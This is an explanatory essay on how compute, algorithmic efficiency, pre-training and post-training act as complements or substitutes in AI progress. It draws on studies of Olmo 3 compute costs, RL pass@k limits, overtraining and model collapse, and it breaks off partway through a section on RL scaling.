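# Complementarities between pre-training, post-training and hardware as drivers of AI progress

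## The inputs to AI progress and what it means for them to be complements

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, improve through several inputs. Developers buy more and faster chips. They use them first for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data, and then for post-training, which covers all later training, from fine-tuning on chosen examples to reinforcement learning. Researchers look for methods and data that let a model reach the same ability with less computation. A finished model also needs chips to run, and it often gives better answers when it can use more of them.

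Economists call two inputs complements, roughly, when each depends on the other, and substitutes when one can replace the other. If the inputs to AI progress are good substitutes, fast progress in one of them, such as cheaper chips or much more automated research labour, can sustain AI progress as a whole. If they are strong complements, overall progress slows until the other inputs catch up. But "complement" has two meanings, and inputs can be complements in one sense and not the other, so an argument about bottlenecks can go wrong by switching between them.

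### One model from raw data to release

The inputs are easiest to see in a model whose makers published nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, did this for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language removed 84.6% of them, and removing duplicates cut the remaining 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. The team added scientific PDFs, code and mathematical pages to make a pool of about 9 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. It then drew a training mix of just under 6 trillion tokens from this pool.

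Choosing the mix also took computation. The team trained many small models, each with 30 million parameters, on different mixes of the sources. It then fitted a regression to predict test score from the mix and picked the mix with the best predicted score. The team used the small models only to make this choice.

Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens then took about 45 days, most of them on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and one on long documents. The team counts both as part of building the base model. Post-training took about nine days. It began with fine-tuning on examples of step-by-step reasoning, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model makes attempts, a program or another model scores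 them, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The whole run lasted about 56 days and would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

That figure leaves out most of the work. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the chip-hours behind the whole Olmo 3 family and counted 8.34 million, of which 82.2% went to development: failed runs, searches over settings, trials of data recipes. Pre-training had the lowest development share, 68.5%, because its final runs are so large. In every later stage development took more than 91%. (The count excludes another 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip, which the team spent generating synthetic training data.)

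Olmo 3 is small by the standards of leading companies, but the pattern also appears elsewhere. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. For the speech model Moshi, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) gives less than 4% for training the final models and 71% for designing the architecture and tuning its settings. The company estimates have wide error bars and measure spending. The gap would be somewhat smaller in arithmetic operations, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do. The remainder also includes synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. Still, these four quite different developers all spent most of their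 development compute on something other than the model they released.

### Three uses for the same chips

Compute therefore enters AI progress in at least three places, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat them as separate inputs:

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It raises that model's capabilities.
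- Experimental compute goes to trial runs and research. It raises the rate at which researchers find better methods, and so affects later models.
- Inference compute runs trained models, whether for customers or for the developer's own researchers.

Hardware progress feeds all three, since a better chip delivers more operations per dollar whatever its owner does with it.

These inputs overlap more than the list suggests. RL depends on inference, because the model has to generate attempts that can be scored before it can be updated. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues found that generating attempts took 87% of the energy used in the post-training specific to that version. The chips that did the updating were idle about three quarters of the time because they were waiting for attempts, so making them faster would barely have helped. This is a small-scale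 example of a bottleneck, a scarce input that limits output however much the other inputs grow.

The Olmo split between stages need not hold for other models. Pre-training proper took about 86% of the chip-hours in the final runs leading to Olmo's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and RL took about 8%. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) includes a guess that the RL run for OpenAI's o3 used about as much compute as GPT-4's entire pre-training.

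### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

The remaining input is knowledge. Algorithmic efficiency, usually written $A$, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with a third of the compute, $A$ triples. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year.

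Multiplying efficiency $A$ by training compute $T$ gives effective compute, $A \times T$, the amount of computation needed to produce the same model with the old methods. This puts research and hardware on one scale. Redwood Research, for example, guessed that training compute grows 3.5-fold a year and efficiency 4.5-fold, so effective compute grows about 16-fold a year.

The efficiency term in estimates of effective compute is uncertain. In a February 2026 essay, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gave a best guess that efficiency grows tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The essay also calls "algorithmic progress" a probable misnomer, because much of the gain may come from better data. Some data improvements fit the idea of a multiplier on compute reasonably well. A better filter, for example, is a few lines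 of code that improve every later training run. But Redwood Research points out that buying data, or paying people to build practice tasks for RL, works differently. A developer accumulates such data by spending, much as it accumulates chips, and the purchase does not multiply the value of each unit of training compute as neatly as a better filter does. Effective compute is a useful simplification, but it does not properly account for purchased data.

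The product also assumes that a better method is worth the same factor at every scale of training, which may be false for some important methods.

### More payoff, or no replacement

The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If 1% more training compute yields 0.5% more of some output, the elasticity is 0.5.

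In everyday use, two inputs are complements when having more of one increases the gain from adding more of the other. Effective compute, $C = A \times T$, appears to fit this definition exactly if we use it to measure capability, with $A$ for algorithmic efficiency and $T$ for the amount of hardware. When $A$ is 1, raising $T$ from 10 to 20 adds 10 units of capability. When $A$ is 3, the same increase adds 30, so better algorithms have tripled the gain from hardware.

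If we instead measure capability by its logarithm, then $\log C = \log A + \log T$, and doubling $T$ adds $\log 2$ whether the algorithms are good or bad. The interaction disappears, even though the models, chips and research are unchanged.

Whether two inputs are complements can depend on how output is measured, and AI has no agreed unit of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a slope of about 6.5 points per unit of natural log, or 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute. That gain is the same at any level of algorithmic efficiency, so the two inputs do not interact when capability is measured in ECI points. For their main calculation, however, they define capability as the exponential of the index. On that scale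 the inputs interact strongly, because better algorithms increase the gain from additional compute. A company deciding whether to buy chips can measure output in revenue, but a forecaster looking at a benchmark score has no comparable unit to use. The claim that better algorithms "make compute more valuable" therefore means little without a stated unit.

The other meaning of complement avoids this. It concerns how much more of one input a laboratory needs to keep output constant when it loses some of the other. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs that goes with a one per cent change in the rate at which one replaces the other at constant output. If $\sigma$ is above one, the inputs are gross substitutes, and the plentiful one can stand in for the scarce one. If $\sigma$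 is below one, they are gross complements, and the scarce one limits output.

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, does not depend on the scale used to measure output, because changing the scale does not change which combinations of inputs produce the same output. In $C = A \times T$, halving the compute always requires doubling the efficiency to keep $C$ the same, so $\sigma$ is exactly one. It is still one if we measure output as $\log C$, or on any other scale that ranks models in the same order.

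### A worked example

To see what different values of $\sigma$ imply, one needs a formula that holds it constant. Economists built one to study how machines and labour combine in industry, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research, with $K$ for research compute and $L$ for research labour:

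$$F(K, L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much each input matters at the start. The formula is undefined at $\sigma = 1$, so we use its limit there, the Cobb-Douglas function $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. Doubling both inputs always doubles output.

In this example, the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, so output is also 1. One input then grows while the other stays fixed.

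| Elasticity of substitution | Output when one input grows 10-fold | Output when it grows 100-fold | Ceiling | Gain from then doubling the fixed input (after the 10-fold growth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none | 21% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none | 41% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 83% |

At the starting point the three cases are almost indistinguishable, because one per cent more of either input gives half a per cent more output in all of them. After one input has grown tenfold, another one per cent of it adds about 0.76% to output at an elasticity of substitution of 2, 0.5% at 1, and 0.09% at 0.5. The plain elasticity describes the slope at the current mix of inputs, and the elasticity of substitution describes how that slope changes as the inputs get out of balance.

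The bottom row describes an ordinary situation. Suppose a job consists of two necessary steps, each accounting for half the total cost, and one becomes ten times cheaper. The total falls from 1 to 0.55, so the job becomes $1/0.55 \approx 1.8$ times cheaper. Even if that step became free, the other half of the cost would remain, so the gain can't exceed a factor of 2. Cunningham and colleagues use this case to show how AI-driven research could produce a spurt of progress and then stall if AI improves only one of two algorithms that a training run needs.

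Even with an elasticity below one, the ceiling can be far away. At $\sigma = 0.9$ with equal weights, it is 512 times initial output. At $\sigma = 0.5$, it is 2 times initial output with equal weights, but 10 times with a weight of 0.9 on the growing input. If the scarce input grows slowly rather than staying fixed, the ceiling rises with it, and output eventually grows at the same slow rate. Evidence that two inputs are gross complements therefore shows that there is a bottleneck but not how far away it is, which may be what matters for forecasts of the next few years.

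The table also shows why the two meanings of "complement" must be kept separate. At an elasticity of 2 the inputs are gross substitutes, yet each still raises the gain from increasing the other. Doubling the fixed input adds 0.46 units of output before the other input has grown and 0.90 units afterwards. In the CES function this happens at every finite elasticity of substitution. The proportional gain from the same doubling, however, falls from 46% to 21%. The
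 claim "more compute makes researchers more productive" can therefore be true even if compute is an excellent substitute for researchers, so it does not imply a bottleneck.

### Rivals for money, partners in production

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, describes how easily one input can replace another in production. Inputs can compete for the same budget without being substitutes in this sense. For example, a chip running an experiment cannot train the flagship model at the same time, and a dollar spent on salaries does not buy chips.

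Suppose a laboratory has ten units of money to spend on two equally weighted inputs, each priced at one unit. An even split gives an output of 5 at any elasticity of substitution. A nine-to-one split gives 4 when the elasticity is 2, 3 when it is 1, and 1.8 when it is 0.5. The inputs compete for the same money in every case, but an uneven split reduces output most when they are strong complements.

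What does carry information about $\sigma$ is how the split responds to prices. Whitfill and Wu derive the rule for a company that gets its research done as cheaply as possible. With a wage $w$ and a compute price $r$,

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}.$$

If the price of compute halves and wages stay the same, a company with an elasticity of substitution of 2 quadruples its compute per researcher, and compute's share of its budget rises from one half to two thirds. With an elasticity of 0.5, it buys only 1.4 times as much compute per researcher, and compute's share falls to about 41%. In the second case the inputs are gross complements, so a larger share of the budget goes to the input whose price did not fall.

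Cunningham and colleagues show that, for a company minimising its costs, an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of output with respect to that input, provided that doubling all inputs doubles output. (If the company optimises badly, the share reflects only what it believes about its inputs.) So a laboratory that spends 60% of its research budget on experimental compute would expect 1% more compute to yield 0.6% more research effort. Shares at a single date do not determine $\sigma$, just as the starting point of the worked example did not.

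### Inputs that grew together

The main difficulty with using the historical record is that all the inputs grew at once. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year in the early 2020s, and that the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. When inputs grow together at steady rates, their separate contributions cannot be recovered from the total.

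If efficiency triples, training compute quadruples and capability rises twelvefold every year, an elasticity of 1 for each input fits the data perfectly, since three times four is twelve. An elasticity of zero for efficiency and about 1.8 for compute fits just as well. More years of the same growth would not help distinguish between these two explanations. That would require a year in which one input's growth rate changed relative to the other's.

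The problem is worse for algorithmic efficiency, because nobody observes it directly. Researchers usually infer it as a residual, the part of capability growth that more training compute does not explain, which requires assuming in advance how the two combine. Cunningham and colleagues compare the standard assumption, $C = A \times T$, where $C$ is capability, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $T$ is training compute, with an extreme alternative, $C = \min(A, T) \times T$, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. The two formulas give identical results while $A$ stays below $T$. If compute stops growing and $A$ keeps rising, capability continues to rise under the standard formula, but under the alternative it stops at $T^2$ once $A$ reaches $T$. A forecast of what happens if research speeds up on a fixed stock of chips therefore depends on which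 formula is right, and data from a period when $A$ stayed below $T$ cannot settle that.

Statistical assumptions have to fill the gap, and they can change the estimates substantially. The Epoch AI essay describes an earlier model by the same author, which assumed that software quality depended only on the date, so all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower, and the essay's author acknowledges that the objection has force. Whitfill and Wu's own results also depended on their assumptions. Using 27 yearly observations from four companies, they estimated $\sigma$ to be above or below one depending on whether they accounted for the growing size of frontier models.

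Experiments that change one input and hold the others fixed would avoid these problems. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning amounts of labour and experimental compute to research teams. Since that is expensive, they also suggest a cheaper survey in which managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In the worked example, doubling one input from a balanced start raises output by 46% at an elasticity of 2 and by 33% at 0.5, and managers' estimates would probably be too imprecise to distinguish the two. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the cases much better, because output would be 4.3 times as high at an elasticity of 2 and 1.8 times as high at 0.5, but few managers are likely to have seen a laboratory grow that much while its compute stayed fixed.

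## How pre-training and post-training depend on each other

Researchers can test how pre-training and post-training interact by varying the post-training of one base model or by giving several base models the same post-training. They can't run a similar experiment to see how AI would have developed with fewer chips. The interaction between the two stages is therefore one of the better-tested in AI progress, although nearly all the tests use models far smaller than the leading ones. RL builds on what a model learned in pre-training, and post-trained models in turn write and select data for later pre-training runs.

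### When every attempt fails

How strongly RL reinforces an attempt depends on the other attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model makes a batch of 64 attempts and a program marks each one right or wrong. In GRPO, a widely used version of RL, the weight on each attempt is its score minus the batch average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If 6 of the 64 attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of about 3.1 and each wrong one about −0.3. If none is right, every score equals the average, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the batch, even though it took as much compute as any other.

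How often this happens depends on the base model. If it solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a base model solves each of 1,000 problems once in 10 attempts on average, 64 attempts per problem will produce at least one success on about 999 of them, and typically six successes per problem. If the success rate is instead one in 10,000, the same number of attempts will produce a success on only about six problems, and the model will learn nothing from the other 994.

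| Base model's success rate | Chance of a success in 64 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2% | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.64% | 6,932 |

In the lower rows, the chance of a success is close to $p$ times the number of attempts. Making the base model ten times as likely to solve a problem therefore helps RL get started about as much as making ten times as many attempts. This is an elasticity of substitution of one, so in this range more attempts can always make up for a lower $p$, but the number needed rises quickly as $p$ falls. The substitution fails only when the success rate is exactly zero. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a proof by Davis and Recht that no algorithm of this family can make progress in that case. Language models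 rarely give a correct answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit is how many attempts a developer can afford.

A model can still learn something from problems on which all its attempts fail if the developer gives wrong attempts a negative score and drops the comparison with the batch average. Training then makes the answers the model tried less likely and all other answers, including the right one, slightly more likely. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way, using only problems on which all 8 attempts had failed. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) On two hard benchmarks, the trained model solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. But eight failures are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a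 problem, because a model with a 5% success rate fails eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time.

### Whether RL goes beyond the base model

If RL mostly reinforces what a model already does occasionally, it might make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Researchers test this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. This is ordinary accuracy when $k=1$, and it approximates the share of problems the model can solve at all when $k$ is in the hundreds.

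RL can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. RL raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy rises from 11% to 30%, but expected pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%, because the trained model never solves the second problem, which the base model would almost certainly solve within 256 attempts.

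*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared base models (Qwen2.5 at 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that other teams had trained by RL. On mathematics tests, the RL versions scored higher at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at $k=128$. In an RL run done for the paper, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

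Luck probably doesn't explain why a base model gets the right number when it has enough tries. The team read its solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Coding tests, which a model can hardly pass by guessing, gave the same result.

With each of six RL algorithms, the trained model's single-attempt accuracy stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Some of that gap is probably luck, but the gap still suggests that developers could improve post-training a good deal on a fixed base model before they run out of solutions the base model can already find.

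One reply is that RL needs more time. The team behind ProRL, a 2025 project that ran RL for much longer than usual, reported that prolonged training does enlarge the set of problems a model can solve. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested the released second version, ProRL v2, along with 19 other RL models, against the models they started from. Yang, an independent researcher, split each gain in accuracy into three parts:

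- Finishing: the model gives an answer before it reaches the limit on length.
- Reliability: the answers it does finish are right more often.
- Reach: it solves problems on which its base finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong, minus the same count the other way round.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four physics and mathematics problem sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that initially only the RL model had solved, and confirmed that result for five. The base model solved most of the others when given 56 more attempts.

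When ProRL v2 was tested at the answer length it trained with, its whole gain on physics came from finishing more of its answers. Its reach rises to 6.7 points if problems on which the base model hit the length limit also count as unsolved, but the base model did not have a fair chance at those problems. Across the 20 models, the number of training steps was almost uncorrelated (0.13) with the version of reach that ignores one-off successes. This is fairly strong evidence that longer RL does not by itself enable models to solve new problems in familiar subjects. It is weaker evidence about RL in general, because every model in the comparison started from one that had already learned to reason at length, often by copying a stronger model, and so may have had less left to gain.

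Chen and colleagues object that a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem even once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably high enough that pass@256 on that problem is already close to 100%. Further training on the problem cannot raise pass@256 much, but it concentrates the model on fewer kinds of solution, so the model fails on other problems it could solve before. In their standard run, going from 5 to 20 passes over the training problems raised accuracy on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times also became solvable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses among problems that the base model rarely solves, where training can settle on a wrong approach before the model produces a correct attempt.

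A model's failure on all 256 attempts at a problem is weak evidence that it cannot solve the problem, since a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then redirected training towards problems with no successes, and pass@256 on the AIME 2025 competition rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the three other benchmarks, the gain was less than half a percentage point.

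On ordinary mathematics and coding, published RL methods mostly make a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally. The tests don't cover the largest commercial RL runs or long tasks in which a model acts, sees the result and tries again. Yue and colleagues suggest such tasks as one way to go beyond this limit.

### Habits that pre-training leaves behind

The gains from RL depend on more than the base model's initial success rate. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical RL training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to hit a target. Both models started with similarly low accuracy, but after 250 training steps Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

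The team traced the difference to four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking intermediate results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often before RL began. To test whether the habits mattered, the team fine-tuned Llama on sample solutions that showed them and repeated the RL. Llama then matched or beat Qwen. When the samples were the same length but full of placeholder text, Llama stayed at 30 to 35%, so longer answers alone did not help. Samples with the right habits but wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones.

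Further pre-training on mathematical web pages rich in these habits also let Llama keep pace with Qwen. The gain from RL therefore depended on habits that the base model's accuracy did not measure, and a fairly small change in the data could supply them. Two small models and one puzzle are a narrow basis for a general claim, but the result does show that one base model can be a better starting point for RL than another without scoring higher.

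### Experiments that control both stages

Outsiders seldom know exactly what data public base models were pre-trained on, which weakens tests on those models. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic stories, using the number of operations in each story, from 2 to 10, to set its difficulty. They then ran RL at several levels of difficulty and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

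On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved single-attempt accuracy but never pass@128. On harder problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the RL problems had 11 to 14 operations, which was just beyond the pre-training range but where the base model still occasionally succeeded. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were much too hard, as expected if a model learns little from problems it almost never solves.

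Zhang and colleagues think this reconciles the two camps. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and coding, which pre-training covers heavily, while ProRL's gains came on synthetic tasks at which base models do badly. I find that plausible,

 though Yang's results suggest that such gains do not carry over to physics or competition mathematics.

A second experiment varied the pre-training data, which covered one kind of story thoroughly and another kind only through its simplest problems, with two operations. RL then used both kinds equally. When the second kind made up 0.1% of the pre-training data or less, RL failed to transfer any skill to it. At 1%, RL transferred skill even to problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. In this experiment, RL seems to have needed some pre-training coverage of the second kind, but a little was enough for it to combine simple steps into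 solutions far longer than any of that kind in the pre-training data.

Developers often add a stage called mid-training between pre-training and post-training, as with Olmo 3's two shorter stages. In the arithmetic experiments, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems at equal compute, although the best split of compute between them depended on how hard the target problems were. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers added another 4 to 5% to single-attempt accuracy on these problems. These results don't show where the thresholds lie for models thousands of times larger that are trained on ordinary text.

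Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, worked at a more realistic scale, pre-training four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. They trained one only on general data. For the other three, a fifth of the data consisted of questions with worked answers, drawn from a broad collection of mixed quality, a small set of careful solutions, or both. They then fine-tuned the models on reasoning examples, and afterwards applied RL to the general-data model and the one trained on both collections.

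After pre-training, the model with both collections led the general-data model by 64.1 to 52.7 on average. After RL, it led by 56.7 to 37.9 on average, and by 45.2% to 12.3% on the 2024 AIME competition. The averages fell because the later tests are harder. The team says the advantage widens with each stage, but the set of tests changed between stages, so the 11-point and 19-point gaps are not directly comparable.

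Two other comparisons say more about the interaction:

- The general-data model could not catch up through fine-tuning alone. With twice as much fine-tuning data it averaged 34.0, against 37.3 for the weakest of the other three with the normal amount. This is only a partial control, because the other models had seen up to 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pre-training.
- The model with the broad collection and the model with both collections tied after pre-training, at 64.1. After the same fine-tuning they scored 46.7 and 51.0. As with Qwen and Llama, equal base models gained unequally from the same post-training.

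### When more pre-training hurts

More pre-training can also make a model worse after post-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, a small open model, saved at different points in pre-training, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies improved steadily with more data. Afterwards, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 2% worse on standard benchmarks than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions. It did about as well as a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of its pre-training gave no benefit after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

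"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" argues that long pre-training makes fine-tuning harder because it makes a model's weights more fragile. In its experiments on small models trained from scratch, the same amount of random noise added to the weights did more damage the longer the pre-training had lasted. At first the model improves faster than its fragility grows. Past some point the added fragility outweighs the improvement, and further pre-training leaves the model worse after any sizeable change to its weights. Smaller changes during fine-tuning reduce the damage, but then the model may not learn the new task well.

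A simple linear network shows why. Pre-training there picks up features of the data one at a time, strongest first. Learning the $n$th feature, of strength $s_n$, lowers the error by $s_n^2$. But if later training acts like random noise of variance $\gamma^2$ in the weights, the new feature also exposes the network to at least $2d\gamma^2 s_n$ of extra error, where $d$ is the width of the network. More pre-training therefore does harm once

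$$s_n < 2d\gamma^2.$$

The late, weak features are not worth learning if post-training is going to shake the weights hard.

It is not clear how much this matters for leading models. The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, against roughly 3,000 for the small model, so the larger model may be more resistant to the effect or may not have been trained on enough tokens to show it. Springer and colleagues did not test RL.

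Later work suggests that developers can avoid some of the damage. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, link the fragility to the usual practice of making training steps smaller towards the end of pre-training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training, led to better results after fine-tuning at every learning rate tested. The model with the best pre-training score was not always the best after fine-tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes changing pre-training so that later updates do less harm. If these remedies work at scale, overtraining is a problem caused by tuning each stage separately, and it does not put a fixed limit on how much pre-training is useful.

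### How post-trained models feed later training

Post-trained models also help train their successors. They write worked solutions, sort web pages by quality and rewrite raw text in more useful forms. The Olmo 3 team used 4.9 million chip-hours for this kind of work to produce synthetic data. Developers also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the written answers of a stronger one.

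Distillation seems to extend the range of problems a model can solve, which RL on its own mostly does not. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The distilled version did better at every number of attempts, including the large numbers at which RL models fall behind their base models. A teacher can supply solutions that the student would almost never find on its own. Training on Gandhi and colleagues' sample solutions was also distillation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a post-trained model from Anthropic, wrote them.

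Akter and colleagues provide the best evidence here that pre-training data can improve a model's performance after post-training. Their small set of careful solutions had 1.2 million examples with long reasoning from strong teacher models. After the same fine-tuning, the model that had also trained on this set in pre-training averaged 37.3 points, against 29.9 for the model that had not. Rewriting pre-training text may also help. According to Akter and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues (2024) turned raw text into short questions and answers, and models pre-trained on the result did better after instruction tuning than models pre-trained normally.

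A model can produce useful training data for its successor even on problems it seldom solves, provided the answers can be checked. Suppose it has a 1% chance of solving each of a set of hard problems on any one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it will find a correct solution to about 63% of them. A program discards the failures, and the next model trains on the correct solutions.

This closes a loop in which a better base model gives RL more successes to learn from, the post-trained model writes better data, and that data improves the next base model. Suppose that each point of improvement in one post-trained model leads to $g$ points in the next. If $g$ is below one, an initial gain of 10 points grows to a total of $10/(1-g)$. At $g=0.5$, for example, each gain is half the previous one and the total is 20 points. The improvement continues without outside help only if $g$ stays at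 one or above. These experiments show that a strong teacher can improve a weaker student, but none of them measures $g$, because each used a teacher from another, usually stronger, line of models instead of the student's own predecessor.

### Model collapse

The main objection to the loop is that models which learn from other models' output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. Researchers call this model collapse. Suppose that one document in a collection of $N$ covers some obscure subject. A model learns the collection perfectly and writes $N$ new documents, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that the subject does not appear among them is

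$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^N \approx 37\%.$$

Once the subject is gone, no later model can recover it. The subject has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds. This loss occurs even with a perfect learner, and real models would add errors of their own.

The usual reply is that developers can keep the original data when they add synthetic text. Obscure documents then make up a smaller share of the training set but remain in it. Akter and colleagues kept 80% general data in every mix. A second reply is that checking adds information. When a program keeps only correct solutions, the next model trains on a better set of solutions than the last one wrote.

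Checking that solutions are correct does not keep them varied. An RL-trained model that has settled on fewer ways of solving problems, as in the pass@k results, will write a narrower set of solutions, even if every one is correct. Akter and colleagues' results suggest that narrow data works poorly for pre-training. On its own, the small set of careful solutions raised the average after pre-training by 2.3 points, while the broad collection raised it by 11.4. Their study covers a single generation, so it cannot show whether such losses build up. The risk is probably lowest in mathematics and programming, where a checker can accept an unusual solution as readily as a common one, and higher in subjects where another model has to judge what is good.

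## How far RL and inference compute can replace pre-training compute

A developer can use additional compute to improve results through longer pre-training, more RL, or longer reasoning at inference. The exchange rate between two of these uses is how much one must increase to give the same improvement as a given increase in the other. Researchers usually express it in multiples, such as a tenfold increase in RL compute matching a threefold increase in inference compute, because scores tend to rise with the logarithm of compute. The rate applies to a particular mix of inputs and may no longer hold once one of them has grown a hundredfold.

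### How RL performance grows with compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to find out how success in RL depends on compute. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. For a fixed model and training set, an S-shaped curve fitted the results:

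$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the success rate before RL, $R_C$ is the rate after an amount $C$ of RL compute, and $A$ is the ceiling that the rate approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. At $B=2$, roughly the value for the team's best recipe, a run has made 10% of its gain by $C_{\text{mid}}/3$ and 90% by $3C_{\text{mid}}$, so 80% of the gain comes within a ninefold increase in compute. Getting from 90% to 99% takes another 3.3-fold increase.

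The team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, and the second half followed the prediction closely.

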